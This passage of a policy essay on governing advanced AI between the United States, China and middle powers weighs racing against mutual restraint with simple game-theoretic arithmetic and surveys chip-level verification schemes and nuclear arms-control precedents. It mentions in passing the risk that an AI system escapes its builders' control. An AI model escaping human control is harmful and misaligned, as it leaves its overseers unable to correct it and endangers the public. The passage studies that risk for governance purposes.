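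A platform for innovation would not obviously restrain Chinese developers, and the organisation could not restrain American ones because the United States has not joined. China also has less to offer members than the United States does. Sinocism quotes an executive at a large Chinese technology company who calls the country's AI industry "precarious" without access to data centres abroad, because Chinese chips still perform far worse than Nvidia's.

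Competition between two groups could make safety rules harder to adopt. Suppose an American-led group offers a country technology worth 10 but requires safety checks that reduce that value by 4, while a Chinese-led group offers technology worth 8 and requires nothing. The country would gain 6 from the first and 8 from the second, so it would join the Chinese-led group. To win the country over, the American-led group would have to improve its offer or drop the checks. Pax Silica requires no safety checks either, so both groups already compete mainly on access.

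A second group could also help by giving countries a choice of supplier, which would make them less dependent on decisions made in Washington. A body that includes Chinese engineers might also one day get inspectors into laboratories that would never admit Americans. It would first need the power to inspect, and China would have to accept inspections at home.

### A coalition of middle powers

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together or be at the mercy of stronger states. On AI, he wanted democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that run the biggest data centres).

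Some proposals would have such countries build advanced AI together. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a shared laboratory that would cost tens of billions of euros and is named after the particle physics centre near Geneva. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) similarly argues for pooling several countries' talent and computing power. These projects would make their members less dependent and give them experts who could check other countries' assurances. They would also add a competitor to the race, unless members tied their project to limits on what it could build.

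Other proposals would use middle powers' economic weight to restrain the leaders. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose an agreement meant to deter anyone from building superintelligence, even a superpower reluctant to join. The pressure on non-members would increase as membership grew.

A few countries could exert considerable pressure because they control steps in making advanced chips. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, Japan supplies other essential equipment and materials, and South Korea makes much of the memory. But an embargo on new chips would leave the existing ones running. If a country planned to double its computing power every year and an embargo stopped all growth, after two years it would have a quarter of the power it had planned, but still as much as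 when the embargo began.

The United States could also retaliate, since the Dutch machines contain American parts, and South Korea and Japan depend on American forces for their defence. Snidal's small group worked because no member was powerful enough to be better off without the others. A coalition against the United States would have to hold together while the United States offered each member a reason to leave.

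### How the alternatives compare

The table includes the present American-led arrangements for comparison.

| | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Speed | Acceptance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-led arrangements | Mostly buyers abroad | The United States, through chips and models | Fast | Some allies uneasy, China opposed |
| US–China agreement | Both leaders, so far very loosely | Each, by ending its own restraint | Fast once both agree | Others have no say |
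| United Nations | Nobody yet | The Security Council, subject to vetoes | Slow | Widest |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Its signatories | Mainly China, through access to technology | Uncertain | 29 signatories, without the United States |
| Middle-power coalition | Its members | Suppliers of chip equipment and memory | Slow to form | Likely American and Chinese resistance |

Only a US–China agreement would directly limit both countries where most of the danger originates. The other alternatives are more useful as additions to it than as replacements. The scientific panel could give both countries an account of the risk that neither had written, and middle powers could provide inspectors whom each country trusts more than it trusts the other.

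### A project led by the United States or joint control with China

Many American strategists would rather win first and make agreements later. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a project under the US government with close allies as partners. He wrote that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage to work on safety, and that it could then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a similar sequence, in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead and then invites others to join on its terms.

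Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for such a race undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, they argue, China would have reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it succeeded. They add that haste would make the winner more likely to lose control of its system. Even if the United States won and kept control, so few people would hold so much power that American democracy might not survive.

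They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

Which game the countries are playing depends largely on whether the winner could control what it built. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state. Winning alone is worth 20 if the winner keeps control and −100 if it does not. With a chance *c* of keeping control, winning alone beats mutual restraint only if

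20*c* − 100(1 − *c*) > 10,

which requires *c* to be above about 92 per cent. A government that puts its chance at 85 per cent would value winning alone at only 2, so it would prefer mutual restraint.

It might still race. Suppose that racing against a rival that also races is worth −10, and that holding back while the rival races is worth −20. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

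10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above about 56 per cent. Katzke and Futerman can be right about the dangers of racing, and each government may still race because it thinks the other more likely than not to cheat.

The disagreement is therefore partly about facts that nobody has established. Supporters of an American lead tend to be more confident that developers can solve the control problem given time, and less confident that China would keep a promise. Their plan also depends on the leader using its lead to take precautions, but the American government has so far been reluctant to give up even a few weeks for testing.

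*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. Any state that sought dominance would risk sabotage of its data centres, so each would hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. But this would work only if each side could detect the other's project in time and disable it without starting a war. A state that doubted it could do this later might strike early.

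Waiting for a decisive lead before offering terms would also make the American offer to China unequal, like the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have required the Soviet Union to give up its atomic project before the United States gave up its weapons. An earlier agreement would be more equal, but the United States would have less to bargain with.

### Hardware that could verify restraint

Verification could raise *p* in this example above the level at which restraint becomes the better choice. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might check a rival's training runs without seeing its models. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The fingerprint does not reveal the model, but the developer cannot later claim that the chip was training a different one. The developer also keeps a record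 of the whole run. Inspectors check that the fingerprints stored on randomly chosen chips match the record and that the record describes a permitted run.

Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of *n* chips would include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 2 per cent, inspectors would catch the violation about 87 per cent of the time by sampling 100 chips and about 99 per cent of the time by sampling 230. But they cannot sample chips that a government has hidden, so Shavit's scheme also requires them to track chips from the factory onwards.

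*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, proposes devices that would also prevent some violations. A separate processor in a sealed, tamper-resistant case would check what the chip was doing and block work that broke agreed rules. The two governments would have to approve any change to those rules. In 2001, Mahley described a conflict in which stronger inspections would have exposed more secrets. Such devices could ease that conflict because they could show that a chip had followed the rules without revealing anything else.

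Rivals would first have to trust the device. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips it was selling to China, and Nvidia denied there were any. China would be unlikely to trust a device built into an American chip unless its own engineers could examine the design and test samples. The United States would want the same for Chinese chips. Millions of existing chips also lack such devices, so inspectors would need other methods for years.

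*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six largely independent approaches to detecting violations, including features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If the approaches were fully independent and each had only a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 95 per cent. Several of them still need a great deal of research.

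### How far nuclear precedents carry over

Nuclear arms control shows that hostile states can accept inspectors, as the Soviet Union and the United States did at each other's missile plants. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker concluded that governments could reduce the difficulty of verifying AI agreements to a level that inspectors had handled in nuclear arms control, but only with substantial preparation. He recommended developing inspection methods that protect secrets and setting up an incomplete system early, so that governments could quickly fill the gaps once they had the political will.

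The comparison is weaker when it comes to setting limits. The IAEA can keep using its figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium because physics determines how much a bomb requires, but the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated from models released up to 2023 that it halved about every eight months. At that rate, a limit that was right when governments signed an agreement would be eight times too high after two years. An AI agreement would need a body that could revise its limits quickly, which most arms treaties did not have.

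AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments built and controlled nuclear weapons, so a promise by two leaders covered almost everything that mattered. But private companies build the most advanced AI and sell it to ordinary customers. A government may not know that a company's system has caused an incident, and limits on AI would reduce the companies' sales in a way that limits on warheads never did.

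AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that favours cooperation. A nuclear warhead mainly threatens the country it is aimed at, but an AI system that escapes control could harm its builder first. Each government would then have some reason to show restraint even if its rival did not, as the United States had reason to cut ozone-depleting chemicals even if other countries did not.

The nuclear record is less encouraging about speed. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, nine years later. If AI agents kept improving at the pace the UN panel reported, the size of the tasks they could handle would double 15 to 27 times in a period that long.
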